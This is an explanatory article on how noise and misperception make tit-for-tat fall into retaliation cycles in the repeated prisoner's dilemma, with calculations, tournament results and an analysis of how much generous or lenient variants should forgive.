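# Noise and misperception in reciprocal strategies: how tit-for-tat comes to punish innocent actions, and how forgiving variants respond

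## What is tit-for-tat, and how can a move be misread?

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for games that the same two players play repeatedly. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the last move they saw the other player make. The strategy became famous around 1980, when it won two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Researchers in economics, biology and psychology still use it as a simple model of reciprocity, the habit of returning good for good and harm for harm.

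Tit-for-tat depends on what a player sees, but players sometimes misread a move or make one they did not intend. Game theorists call the chance of either error noise. A tit-for-tat player who mistakes a friendly move for a hostile one punishes a partner who has done nothing wrong. If the partner also plays tit-for-tat, that punishment can start a retaliation cycle, in which each punishment prompts the next. Researchers have proposed several repairs, many of them more forgiving versions of the rule.

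### The prisoner's dilemma

The game is the prisoner's dilemma, which two scientists at the RAND Corporation invented about 1950. Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, illustrates it with two industrial countries that have put up barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both barriers came down, but each does better by keeping its own barrier whatever the other does, so both barriers stay up.

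In the abstract version each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will choose. Axelrod used these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting is therefore better either way, but two players who both reason like this get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

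Game theorists label the four payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone, 0). *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) places two conditions on these payoffs. The first, T > R > P > S, creates the dilemma. The second, 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), matters only when the game repeats. Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. With these payoffs, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they would get by cooperating.

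### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

Repeating the game does not help perfectly rational players cooperate if they know each other to be rational and know when the game will end. Both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to affect. Since nothing can change the last round, the same reasoning applies to the round before it, and so on back to the start. However, Szabó and Fáth note in their review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, that people in experiments do cooperate in games of known length, especially early on.

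This argument no longer holds when the players cannot tell which round will be the last. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w, so that the game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. The partner plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects in every later round. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − w). Defecting from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good whenever w is 1/2 or more.

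Tit-for-tat punishes defection more mildly, because it returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does. This gives a player another way to cheat, which is to defect, cooperate while being punished, and defect again, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. The expected total is 5/(1 − w²), and steady cooperation earns at least as much only when w is at least 2/3. A milder punishment therefore requires a longer expected game to deter cheating.

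Axelrod calls the weight of later rounds "the shadow of the future", and his best-known example comes from the trenches of the First World War. Soldiers on the Western Front, defying their high commands, often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. They did not need to like or trust one another to do this. Axelrod attributes their restraint to the same small units facing each other for long periods, so that each could retaliate if the other broke the arrangement.

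Repeating the game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one player will always defect, the other does best by always defecting too, and each then earns only 1 point per round.

### Four strategies and a notation

A strategy for a repeated game is a plan that gives a move for every possible history. Plans can be arbitrarily complicated, but much of the research on noise uses memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. If the player never randomises, there are 16 memory-one strategies and, by Szabó and Fáth's formula, 65,536 strategies with two rounds of memory.

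Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) defend the restriction on empirical grounds in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*. People have trouble remembering a partner's past moves accurately, and behavioural economists have found that simple rules based on the last interaction describe most of the strategies people use.

Four probabilities, usually written (p<sub>CC</sub>, p<sub>CD</sub>, p<sub>DC</sub>, p<sub>DD</sub>), describe how a memory-one strategy plays after the first round. Each is the probability of cooperating in the next round after one of the four possible outcomes of the last. The first letter is the player's own move and the second is the partner's, so p<sub>CD</sub> is the probability of cooperating after the player cooperated and the partner defected. The opening move must be specified separately.

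| Strategy | Rule | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | Cooperate whatever happens | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Always-defect | Defect whatever happens | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last observed move | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

Tit-for-tat's four numbers follow from its rule. It cooperates after CC and DC, when the partner cooperated, and defects after CD and DD, when the partner defected, regardless of its own last move. Grim trigger differs only in p<sub>DC</sub>. When a player has just defected as punishment and the partner has cooperated, tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating, whereas grim trigger keeps defecting.

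Values between 0 and 1 describe players who randomise, and they can also represent a player who slips. If each intended move comes out as its opposite with probability ε, every p in the list becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). If tit-for-tat slips on one move in a hundred, it becomes (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01).

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod invited scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs that would play it. There were 14 entries, plus a program that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Over 200 rounds, two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, was submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport and won with an average of 504 points, four more than the runner-up. *Is Tit-for-Tat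 the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores.

Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent. It defects only in answer to a defection, so it can never end a match with more points than its partner. It won because its matches tended to go well for both sides. It took at least 595 points in 10 of its 15 pairings, which made up for a few poor results, the lowest of them 225.

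Axelrod then published the results and ran a larger tournament, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). The 62 entrants could use the lessons of the earlier round when designing their programs. They no longer knew how long a match would last, and tit-for-tat won again.

That second victory was likely but not certain. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run on modern machines and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. The outcome varies because some of the programs make random choices. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the replays. Otto Borufsen's program, a variant of tit-for-tat with extra rules for getting out of mutual or alternating defection, won about 31%.

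What did Axelrod think tit-for-tat had got right? He credited four traits:

- It is *nice*, meaning that it is never the first to defect.
- It is *retaliatory*, since it answers a defection at once.
- It is *forgiving*, in that it goes back to cooperating when the partner does.
- It is *clear*, so a partner can soon work out what it is doing and adapt.

Axelrod writes that he began the project believing one should be slow to anger, but the tournaments convinced him of the value of quick retaliation, because a player whose defection goes unanswered learns that defecting can be worthwhile. Tit-for-tat is forgiving only in a limited sense, since it waits for the partner to make the first move towards peace. It does not forgive in the stronger sense of returning to cooperation before the partner does, which is the kind of forgiveness that becomes important under noise.

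It is debatable how far the four traits explain the result. Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the 1979 field to work out what would have happened under a two-stage format, with three groups of five and a final among the group winners. Tit-for-tat won in 11% of the 756,756 possible group draws, while the original runner-up won in 30%. Being nice was a much more reliable advantage than playing tit-for-tat, since the eight nice programs together took 99.7% of the wins.

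Neither tournament included noise. Each program always made the move it had chosen and received a correct report of the other's move. Retaliating promptly carries little risk under those conditions, because every defection a program sees is deliberate. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of flipping each intended move, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program slipped to tenth place, and tit-for-tat finished below it. They add that the comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have planned for errors if the rules had included them.

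### Execution errors and perception errors

A move can go wrong in two ways. In an execution error, a player makes a move it did not intend, and both players see the move correctly. In a perception error, a player makes the move it intended, but the partner sees the opposite move.

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, give an everyday example of an execution error: a driver who means to be on time for an appointment takes the wrong exit and arrives late. Both people know that the driver was late. Van Lange and his colleagues also mention someone who cannot answer an e-mail because the network is down. If we change that example slightly, it becomes a perception error. Suppose Ann cooperates by sending Ben a prompt, helpful reply, but the network loses it and Ben sees no answer.

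The important difference lies in what each of them knows afterwards:

| | Execution error | Perception error |
|---|---|---|
| What Ann meant to do | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| What Ann did | Defect | Cooperate |
| What Ben saw | Defect | Defect |
| Ann's record of the round | "I defected" | "I cooperated" |
| Ben's record of the round | "Ann defected" | "Ann defected" |
| Who knows that something went wrong | Ann | Nobody |

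Ben sees the same thing in both columns, and he would also see it if Ann had defected on purpose. From a single round, he cannot tell an accident from a misreading or from real hostility.

Szabó and Fáth observe that execution errors usually become common knowledge, whereas after a perception error the players continue with different records of the game. So Ann can see why Ben retaliates for her late arrival, but his retaliation over the lost e-mail looks to her like an unprovoked defection. If she plays tit-for-tat, she will punish it, and Ben, who thinks he was only answering her defection, will mistake her punishment for a new one. Game theorists use the term private monitoring for situations in which each player has only its own noisy signal of the other's move and does not know what signal the other received.

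A misreading can persist only if the payoffs don't reveal it. A player who cooperated and then saw an exact score would know whether the partner had cooperated too, since the score would be 3 if so and 0 if not. Anyone modeling perception errors must therefore assume either that players don't see their true payoffs in time or that the payoffs depend on the faulty signal itself. The lost e-mail fits the second assumption, because Ben never gets his answer.

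Van Lange and colleagues deliberately merge the two kinds of error in their experiments. They define noise as a gap between intended and actual outcomes that the actor knows about and the partner does not. The actor therefore knows about the error, as Ann does after an execution error but not after a perception error. Van Lange and colleagues also point out that noise can be favourable, as when a player's behaviour turns out better for the partner than the player intended. They expect favourable noise to cause less trouble, because people look harder for motives when an outcome has hurt them and tend to attribute others' behaviour to character rather than circumstance.

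Some remedies, such as contrite tit-for-tat, work only if a player can know that it has made a mistake. A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistaken defection without striking back. Boerlijst and colleagues show that two such players soon recover from an execution error, but that a perception error can leave them trading punishments just as ordinary tit-for-tat players do. Ann, for example, cannot be contrite about an e-mail she believes Ben has read. A player who leaves some defections unpunished does not need to know whose mistake it was, or whether there was one, but will also leave some deliberate defections unpunished.

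## Why does one misread move start a cycle of retaliation?

Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat and have cooperated from the start. In round 2 Ann cooperates, but Ben misreads her move as a defection. Neither makes another mistake.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Points (Ann, Ben) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both open with cooperation |
| 2 | C | C | 3, 3 | Ben misreads Ann's move as a defection |
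| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 | Ben copies the defection he thinks he saw |
| 4 | D | C | 5, 0 | Ann copies Ben's defection; Ben copies Ann's cooperation |
| 5 | C | D | 0, 5 | Each again copies the other's last move |
| 6 | D | C | 5, 0 | And so on |

In round 4 Ben cooperates because he saw Ann cooperate in round 3, but Ann defects because Ben defected in that round. From then on, each defects in the round after the other does. Either could stop the cycle by cooperating once when the rule calls for defection, but a tit-for-tat player never does that.

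An execution error has the same effect. If Ann had really defected by accident in round 2, she would have earned 5 points in that round and Ben none, but every later round would match the table.

The cycle lowers each player's average score from 3 points a round to 2.5, a moderate loss. Another error can end the cycle, but it can also lower the scores further.

### What a second error does

In round 6, Ann defects and Ben cooperates. With no further error, Ann would cooperate in round 7 and Ben would defect. If Ben misreads Ann's defection as cooperation, he cooperates too, and both go on cooperating until the next mistake. If instead Ann misreads Ben's cooperation as defection, she defects again while Ben punishes her for round 6. Each then keeps defecting in response to the other's defection, and each earns 1 point a round.

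If both kinds of misreading are equally likely, the cycle is as likely to end in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is also hard to leave. If one player mistakes a defection for cooperation, the two only go back to alternating punishments. They then need another error of the same kind to restore cooperation, and may instead mistake cooperation for defection and return to mutual defection.

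### Why each player thinks the other started it

As with the lost e-mail, each player has a record in which the other defected first. Ann recorded Ben's first defection in round 3, but Ben had already recorded one by Ann in round 2. Their records differ only on Ann's move in round 2. In both records, the player keeping the record defected only right after the other did.

Ann and Ben would keep retaliating even if they learned what really happened in round 2, as long as they kept playing tit-for-tat. After an execution error, Ann knows that she started the cycle, but under tit-for-tat she still copies Ben's last move, whether it was an attack or a punishment for one. Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, calls the result a vendetta. His real-world example of a perception error is the Soviet shooting down of Korean Air Lines Flight 007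 in 1983. The Soviet government later claimed that the airliner had been on a spy mission.

### The long-run average

How much do two tit-for-tat players lose if errors keep happening? The calculation treats their match as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present state. There are four states, one for each combination of moves. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, sets out the chances of moving between them when each player independently misreads the other's move with probability ε. Ann's move comes first in each pair:

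| This round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| **CD** | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| **DC** | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| **DD** | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

The large entry in each row, (1 − ε)², is the chance that neither player errs. When neither errs, CC and DD repeat, and CD and DC alternate, which is the retaliation cycle.

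In the long run the share of rounds spent in each state settles down, so that the flow into a state equals the flow out. Suppose that each state has a share of one quarter. The flow into CC is then a quarter of the sum of the first column:

¼ × [(1 − ε)² + 2ε(1 − ε) + ε²] = ¼ × [(1 − ε) + ε]² = ¼

The other columns contain the same entries in a different order, so equal quarters balance there too. No other set of shares balances, because when ε lies strictly between 0 and 1 the players can get from any state to any other. Each player therefore cooperates half the time and earns an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round. The same figures hold for execution errors, because both kinds of error change tit-for-tat's four probabilities in exactly the same way, as El Seidy, Arafat and Taha (2013) point out in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games*.

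Another way to get the answer, without the table, is to treat the match as two independent chains of copied moves. Ben copies Ann's first move in round 2, Ann copies it back in round 3, and so on. The other chain starts with Ben's first move. Each copy has a chance ε of being wrong, and an error lasts until another error on the same chain reverses it. After enough copies, each chain is equally likely to carry cooperation or defection. The players are at peace when both chains carry cooperation, in a retaliation cycle when only one does, and in mutual defection when neither does.

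In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) showed that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. The payoff of 2.25 is what two players would get by tossing coins. Molander proposed some unconditional generosity as a remedy, an idea behind generous tit-for-tat. In *Another side of Tit For Tat. Verifying an article from the 1980s*, Glynatsi (2017) simulated matches between two tit-for-tat players and matches between tit-for-tat and a random player. The average scores agreed with Molander's claim.

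Noisy tit-for-tat players match the coin-tossers' score of 2.25 only on average. When errors are rare, they spend long stretches at peace, in alternating punishment or in mutual defection. That average also comes from tit-for-tat playing against itself. Measuring how it does against a mix of other strategies takes a separate test, such as the noisy tournament that Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) held in *When in Doubt* to look for better alternatives. Tit-for-tat came eighth of thirteen there, according to Ioannou.

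### Why fewer errors do not raise the average

The long-run average does not depend on the error rate ε, so two players who each err once in a thousand rounds end up with the same average as two who err once in ten.

The reason is that errors both start retaliation and end it. At an error rate of 1% per player, the chance that at least one player errs in a given round is about 2%, so mutual cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average. Since mutual cooperation takes up only a quarter of all rounds, each period of retaliation must last about 150 rounds on average. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% lengthens cooperation to about 500 rounds, but it also lengthens retaliation to about 1,500, because the errors that would restore cooperation take ten times as long to occur.

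When the error rate ε is exactly zero, the average payoff jumps from 2.25 to 3, because players who open with cooperation keep cooperating forever. The four states then fall into three groups, and play cannot move between them: permanent cooperation, permanent alternation and permanent mutual defection. Any positive error rate connects the groups. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) gives the time needed to leave a group as roughly 1/ε rounds, after which the starting point gradually stops mattering. Leaving takes longer as ε shrinks, but it always happens eventually in an endless game.

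In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) found a similar jump in a population model where players imitate successful neighbours on a network. They measured how much repeating the game helps cooperation spread. When every available rule was a fixed response to the partner's last move, as tit-for-tat is, repetition helped a great deal without errors and not at all once there was any error. When the rules also took account of the player's own last move, repetition still helped cooperation at low error rates and hindered it only at higher ones.

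### When the result weakens

Real games end. Whether two tit-for-tat players come anywhere near the 2.25 average depends on how the length of the game compares with the time that errors take to do their work. Working forward from an opening round of mutual cooperation gives these average payoffs per round:

| Length of game | 1% errors per player | 0.1% errors per player |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 2.95 | 3.00 |
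| 200 rounds | 2.46 | 2.90 |
| 2,000 rounds | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| No end | 2.25 | 2.25 |

In matches of 200 rounds, the length Axelrod used in his first tournament, a pair of tit-for-tat players would lose more than a sixth of their points with a 1% error rate. With a 0.1% error rate, they would lose about 3% of their points.

Geritz concludes that two tit-for-tat players spend most of their time cooperating when errors are rare. This is compatible with Molander's seemingly opposite result because Geritz fixes the probability w that another round follows and lets the error rate ε shrink, whereas Molander fixes the error rate and lets the game run on. In Geritz's case, the share of rounds spent in mutual cooperation is about 1 − 2wε/(1 − w), which approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. This approximation holds only if errors are rare compared with the chance that the game ends after a given round. With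 1% errors, the exact share is about 86% for an expected length of 10 rounds. It falls to 47% for an expected length of 100 rounds, where the approximation gives a negative number.

Impatience has the same effect as an early end. A player who values each round at 90% of the one before weighs payoffs as if the game had a 10% chance of stopping after every round, so a feud that probably lies 50 rounds away hardly matters to that player.

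The result that the four outcomes each occur a quarter of the time assumes that players misread cooperation and defection equally often. If they instead mistake cooperation for defection with probability a and defection for cooperation with probability b, each chain of copying is in cooperation a share p = b/(a + b) of the time, and the average payoff is 1 + 3p − p². The payoff falls to about 1.69 if players misread cooperation three times as often as defection, and rises to about 2.69 if they misread defection three times as often as cooperation. As before, it depends only on the ratio of the two error rates.

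Players whose only error is to misread defection as cooperation keep cooperating, as they did from the start, and keep earning their 3 points. If they instead misread only cooperation as defection, they end up in mutual defection and stay there, because that kind of error can't restore cooperation.

### Grim trigger under noise

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* groups grim trigger with strict tit-for-tat as punitive strategies in which accidental defections set off cascades of retaliation. Yet grim trigger does much worse than tit-for-tat. El Seidy and colleagues built on *Automata, repeated games and noise* (Nowak, Sigmund and El-Sedy, 1995) to calculate long-run results for all 16 memory-one strategies that do not randomise. Two grim-trigger players who make execution errors end up in mutual defection almost all the time. With the payoffs used here, each earns about 1 + 4ε points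 a round, where ε is the error rate, or 1.04 points at an error rate of 1%.

At a 1% error rate, mutual cooperation between two grim-trigger players breaks down after about 50 rounds, about as often as between tit-for-tat players, but it returns differently. Under the memory-one version of grim trigger, a player cooperates only after a round in which both cooperated, so two defecting players can resume cooperation only if both cooperate by mistake in the same round. That happens about once in 10,000 rounds. A grim-trigger player who never forgets a defection would keep defecting even then.

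Copying cooperative moves, even accidental ones, is therefore worth more than a point a round to tit-for-tat in a long noisy game. Because of this copying, accidental cooperation and accidental defection affect later play equally.

### How errors change which strategies last

Biologists also want to know whether a strategy can persist in a population. They call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, rare newcomers with a different rule do worse and die out. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) considered strategies that do not randomise and found none that met this test.

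Without errors, different strategies can be impossible to tell apart. An unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players cooperates in every round and earns 3 points each time, just as its neighbours do. Unconditional cooperators can therefore multiply by chance until there are enough of them for a defector to exploit. Errors remove this neutrality, as *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* explains for a version of the game in which players take turns. Strategies that keep up mutual cooperation earn the same against each other only until someone makes an error. After that, their payoffs also depend on how quickly each returns to cooperating.

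By El Seidy and colleagues' figures, an unconditional cooperator facing tit-for-tat earns about 3 − 4ε points a round, or 2.96 when the execution error rate ε is 1%, while tit-for-tat players earn only 2.25 from one another. An unconditional cooperator entering a tit-for-tat population therefore does better than the residents from the start and no longer depends on chance to spread. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* traces this weakness to tit-for-tat's inability to distinguish an unconditional cooperator from another tit-for-tat player.

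Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein identified the problem in 1984, in a short commentary on gaps in the logic of tit-for-tat. After a mistake, a tit-for-tat player facing another one may do better by ignoring the rule. Suppose Ben has just defected by accident. If Ann punishes him, she starts the cycle and collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If she cooperates anyway, both keep cooperating and she collects 3 points a round. Cooperating is at least as good whenever w is 2/3 or more. The same threshold applies to a player tempted to defect against tit-for-tat in every other round, because that player faces the same choice.

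So in any game long enough for the threat of punishment to work, the player who has to punish would do better not to, except at exactly 2/3, where it makes no difference. Without errors this never comes up, because nobody defects and nobody has to punish.

Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, shows that a strategy that does not randomise can be evolutionarily stable if mistakes are always possible. The strategy must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including those that only a mistake could produce. Mistakes make each of these sequences happen occasionally, so a newcomer that responds differently to any of them scores lower. Ordinary tit-for-tat fails this condition for the reason Selten and Hammerstein gave. A modified version, similar to contrite tit-for-tat, meets it.

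Unconditional defection meets it too, since nothing beats defecting against a partner who will defect whatever happens. Mistakes can therefore protect a hostile population from newcomers just as well as they protect a cooperative one. In the model in *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, mistakes let some conditionally cooperative strategies recover from small disturbances in the population, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too small nor too large compared with its cost.

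## How much should a reciprocal player forgive?

A retaliation cycle between two tit-for-tat players would end if one of them let a defection pass. Generous tit-for-tat can do this because it cooperates with a fixed probability g after an observed defection. Like tit-for-tat, it always cooperates after the partner cooperates. In memory-one notation, the strategy is (1, g, 1, g). It is identical to ordinary tit-for-tat when g is 0 and to always-cooperate when g is 1.

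Suppose that Ann defects by accident and that both players forgive each defection with probability g. If Ben doesn't forgive Ann, he punishes her by defecting, she then forgives or punishes that defection, and so on until one of them forgives. Without further errors, the accident leads to (1 − g)/g punishments on average, which is two when g is 1/3 and nine when g is 1/10.

### What forgiveness gains

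Let each intended move come out as its opposite with probability ε. A generous player then cooperates with probability 1 − ε after a cooperative move, and with probability q = ε + (1 − 2ε)g after a defection. In the long run, the share x of moves that are cooperative must reproduce itself from one round to the next:

x = (1 − ε)x + q(1 − x), which gives x = q/(q + ε)

With 1% errors and g = 1/3, q is about 0.337 and x is about 97%. As under tit-for-tat, the two players' moves in any one round belong to separate chains of responses, so the average payoff is again 1 + 3x − x², or about 2.97 points a round. Two tit-for-tat players average 2.25.

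When errors are rare, the payoff is close to 3 − ε/g. Reducing the error rate tenfold therefore reduces the loss about tenfold, but it doesn't change tit-for-tat's long-run average payoff. In Sun and colleagues' population model, when players could respond with intermediate probabilities, the advantage of repetition also shrank only gradually as errors increased.

### The largest safe amount

A player who forgives too readily gives its partner a reason to defect on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* defines generous tit-for-tat by the following value of g, which is the most a player can forgive without creating that incentive:

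g = the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

Each term rules out one way of cheating. The first covers a partner who defects once and then cooperates again. The partner gets T instead of R by defecting, a gain of 2 points. In the next round the generous player punishes with probability 1 − g, and the partner then gets S instead of R, a loss of 3 points. Defecting brings no expected gain if 2 ≤ 3(1 − g), so g can be at most 1/3.

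The second term concerns a partner who always defects. The generous player cooperates with probability g in each round after the first, so the defector averages 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g points in those rounds. This is no more than the 3 points from steady mutual cooperation if g is at most 1/2. The other limit, 1/3, is stricter, so it applies with these payoffs. If mutual defection gave each player 2.5 points instead of 1, the second limit would fall to 1/5 and apply instead.

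Checking two kinds of cheating is enough, even though a partner could follow any plan. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, cite a theorem that against a player who responds only to the partner's last move, some best reply depends only on the partner's own last move and involves no randomising. A partner following such a rule ends up always cooperating, always defecting or alternating between the two, and alternating is just the single defection repeated.

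Lesigang and colleagues study additive games, in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other does. In these games, alternation can be ignored because it is enough to check players who never change their move. Axelrod's payoffs are not additive, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. An alternating player defects when its partner is likely to cooperate, which is when defecting gains more. Against a player with g = 1/3, alternation earns 3 points a round without errors, while constant defection earns 2.33.

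The limit of 1/3 also assumes a long game. If another round follows with probability w, the game may end before the punishment comes, and the limit becomes 1 − 2/(3w). It is about 0.26 for a game that lasts ten rounds on average and falls to zero at w = 2/3. Below that, even tit-for-tat fails to deter this kind of cheating. Errors also lower the limit slightly, to about 0.325 when 1% of moves go wrong.

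A player can safely forgive more when being exploited does more damage, because a cheat then loses more when punished. *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments* (Gevers, 2020) simulated players who moved about a grid, gained or lost energy in each game, and died when it ran out. Gevers made the environment harsher by lowering the sucker's payoff from 0 to as little as −2.5, or by raising the energy needed to stay alive, and found that harsher conditions favoured more generous strategies. The formula predicts part of this. With the simulation's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 0), lowering S from 0 to −2.5 raises the limit on forgiveness from 1/3 to 3/5.

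### What it costs

Molander concluded in 1985 that a player can add some unconditional generosity without risking exploitation. This is true in the sense that a partner cannot do better by cheating than by cooperating, but a partner who cheats anyway still lowers the generous player's score. Without errors, an unconditional defector averages about 2.33 points a round against a player with g = 1/3, who averages 0.67. When the defector plays tit-for-tat instead, both average about 1.

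The long-run averages below show how the gain and the loss grow with g when each player makes execution errors 1% of the time. The last column is for a partner who plans to defect in every other round.

| Probability of forgiving, g | Cooperation between two such players | Points each earns | Unconditional defector earns | Alternating partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 2.25 | 1.07 | 2.49 |
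| 1/10 | 92% | 2.91 | 1.46 | 2.63 |
| 1/3 | 97% | 2.97 | 2.36 | 2.98 |
| 1/2 | 98% | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| 1 (always-cooperate) | 99% | 2.99 | 4.94 | 3.97 |

A small amount of forgiveness provides most of the benefit. Raising the probability of forgiving a defection from 0 to 1/10 adds 0.66 points a round between two generous players. Raising it from 1/10 to 1/3 adds only 0.06 and gives an unconditional defector another 0.90. The usual figure of 1/3 is therefore best treated as an upper limit. It suits a population made up almost entirely of generous players, but a player who expects to meet real defectors would do better to forgive less.

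Forgiveness also has to be unpredictable. *Forgiveness Math*, a Discover article based on interviews with the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, warns that "one in three" is only an average and that it would be a mistake to let the other player know which defections will go unpunished.

### Waiting for a second defection

A player can also be lenient, which means waiting for more than one defection before punishing. The simplest lenient rule is tit-for-two-tats, which cooperates unless the partner has defected twice in a row.

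Tit-for-two-tats handles isolated errors even better than generous tit-for-tat. If Ann defects once by accident, Ben ignores it and no feud begins. He punishes her for accidents only if she defects by accident in two successive rounds, which happens about once in 10,000 rounds at a 1% error rate. Even then, he defects only once if she goes back to cooperating, and she ignores it. Two such players cooperate about 99% of the time and earn about 2.99 points a round.

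Tit-for-two-tats is exploitable because a partner can learn exactly what it tolerates. A partner who defects every other round never defects twice in a row, so it is never punished. It averages 4 points a round, alternating between 5 and 3, while the lenient player alternates between 0 and 3 and averages 1.5. An unconditional defector does much worse than the alternating partner, because it exploits tit-for-two-tats for only two rounds and then earns 1 point a round. Against generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3, the alternating partner earns no more than it would by always cooperating, but generous tit-for-tat keeps cooperating with an unconditional defector about a third of the time.

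Axelrod's tournaments illustrate how much the right amount of forgiveness depends on the opponents. According to Discover, tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, but it came 24th of 63 because other entrants had submitted programs that defected every other round to exploit tolerant players. When Knight and colleagues reran that tournament with 1% errors, tit-for-two-tats dropped to 38th.

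### Does forgiveness win in a mixed field?

The calculations above mostly pair a strategy with a copy of itself. Tournaments test it against other strategies, and the results vary more.

In their noisy tournament, Bendor and colleagues found that generous strategies, defined as those that cooperated more than their partners, did well. This definition is broader than forgiving with a fixed probability, so the result supports generosity in general but not a particular probability such as 1/3.

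In the rerun by Knight and colleagues, by contrast, programs that cooperated less than their opponents tended to do better. Adding 1% errors dropped tit-for-tat from first place to 28th. The new winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, slightly below the tournament average of 65%, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%. The two tournaments had different entrants, which alone could explain the opposite results. In a field of 63 programs, many of them written to exploit others or easy to exploit, a player does better if it can tell which opponents will tolerate defection.

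Generous tit-for-tat was not among the original entries. Knight and colleagues included a version with g = 0.33 when they combined Axelrod's field with a later set of strategies, this time without noise. It came third with 2.819 points a round, just ahead of tit-for-tat with 2.812, and another generous variant came first. Forgiveness therefore did not lower its score overall in that field, even though there were no errors to repair.

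The sociologist Peter Kollock tested forgiveness with computer simulations in 1993. According to *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996), a reply to Kollock, the simulations allowed a variety of cooperative strategies in repeated games. Kollock found that a generous, forgiving strategy beats "an eye for an eye" when players have a non-trivial chance of misperceiving each other's contributions. The reply examines the case where that chance is low.

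The noise level does matter, and a comparison of two groups shows how much. One group plays tit-for-tat and the other plays generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3. Members of each group meet one another and also meet some unconditional defectors. In a match of 200 rounds with 1% errors, the generous players earn about 0.51 points a round more than the tit-for-tat players when they meet their own kind, and about 0.33 less when they meet a defector. The generous group therefore does better overall unless defectors make up more than about 61% of the partners. The same calculation for other conditions gives these break-even shares:

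| Length of match | 1% errors | 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 8% defectors | 0.8% defectors |
| 200 rounds | 61% defectors | 22% defectors |

In short matches with few errors, forgiveness has almost nothing to repair, so a single defector among 130 partners is enough to cancel its benefit. In long matches with frequent errors, forgiveness is beneficial even when most partners are defectors. This pattern fits a rule of thumb that Knight and colleagues repeat from earlier research, that players should retaliate readily in short matches and be generous in noisy settings.

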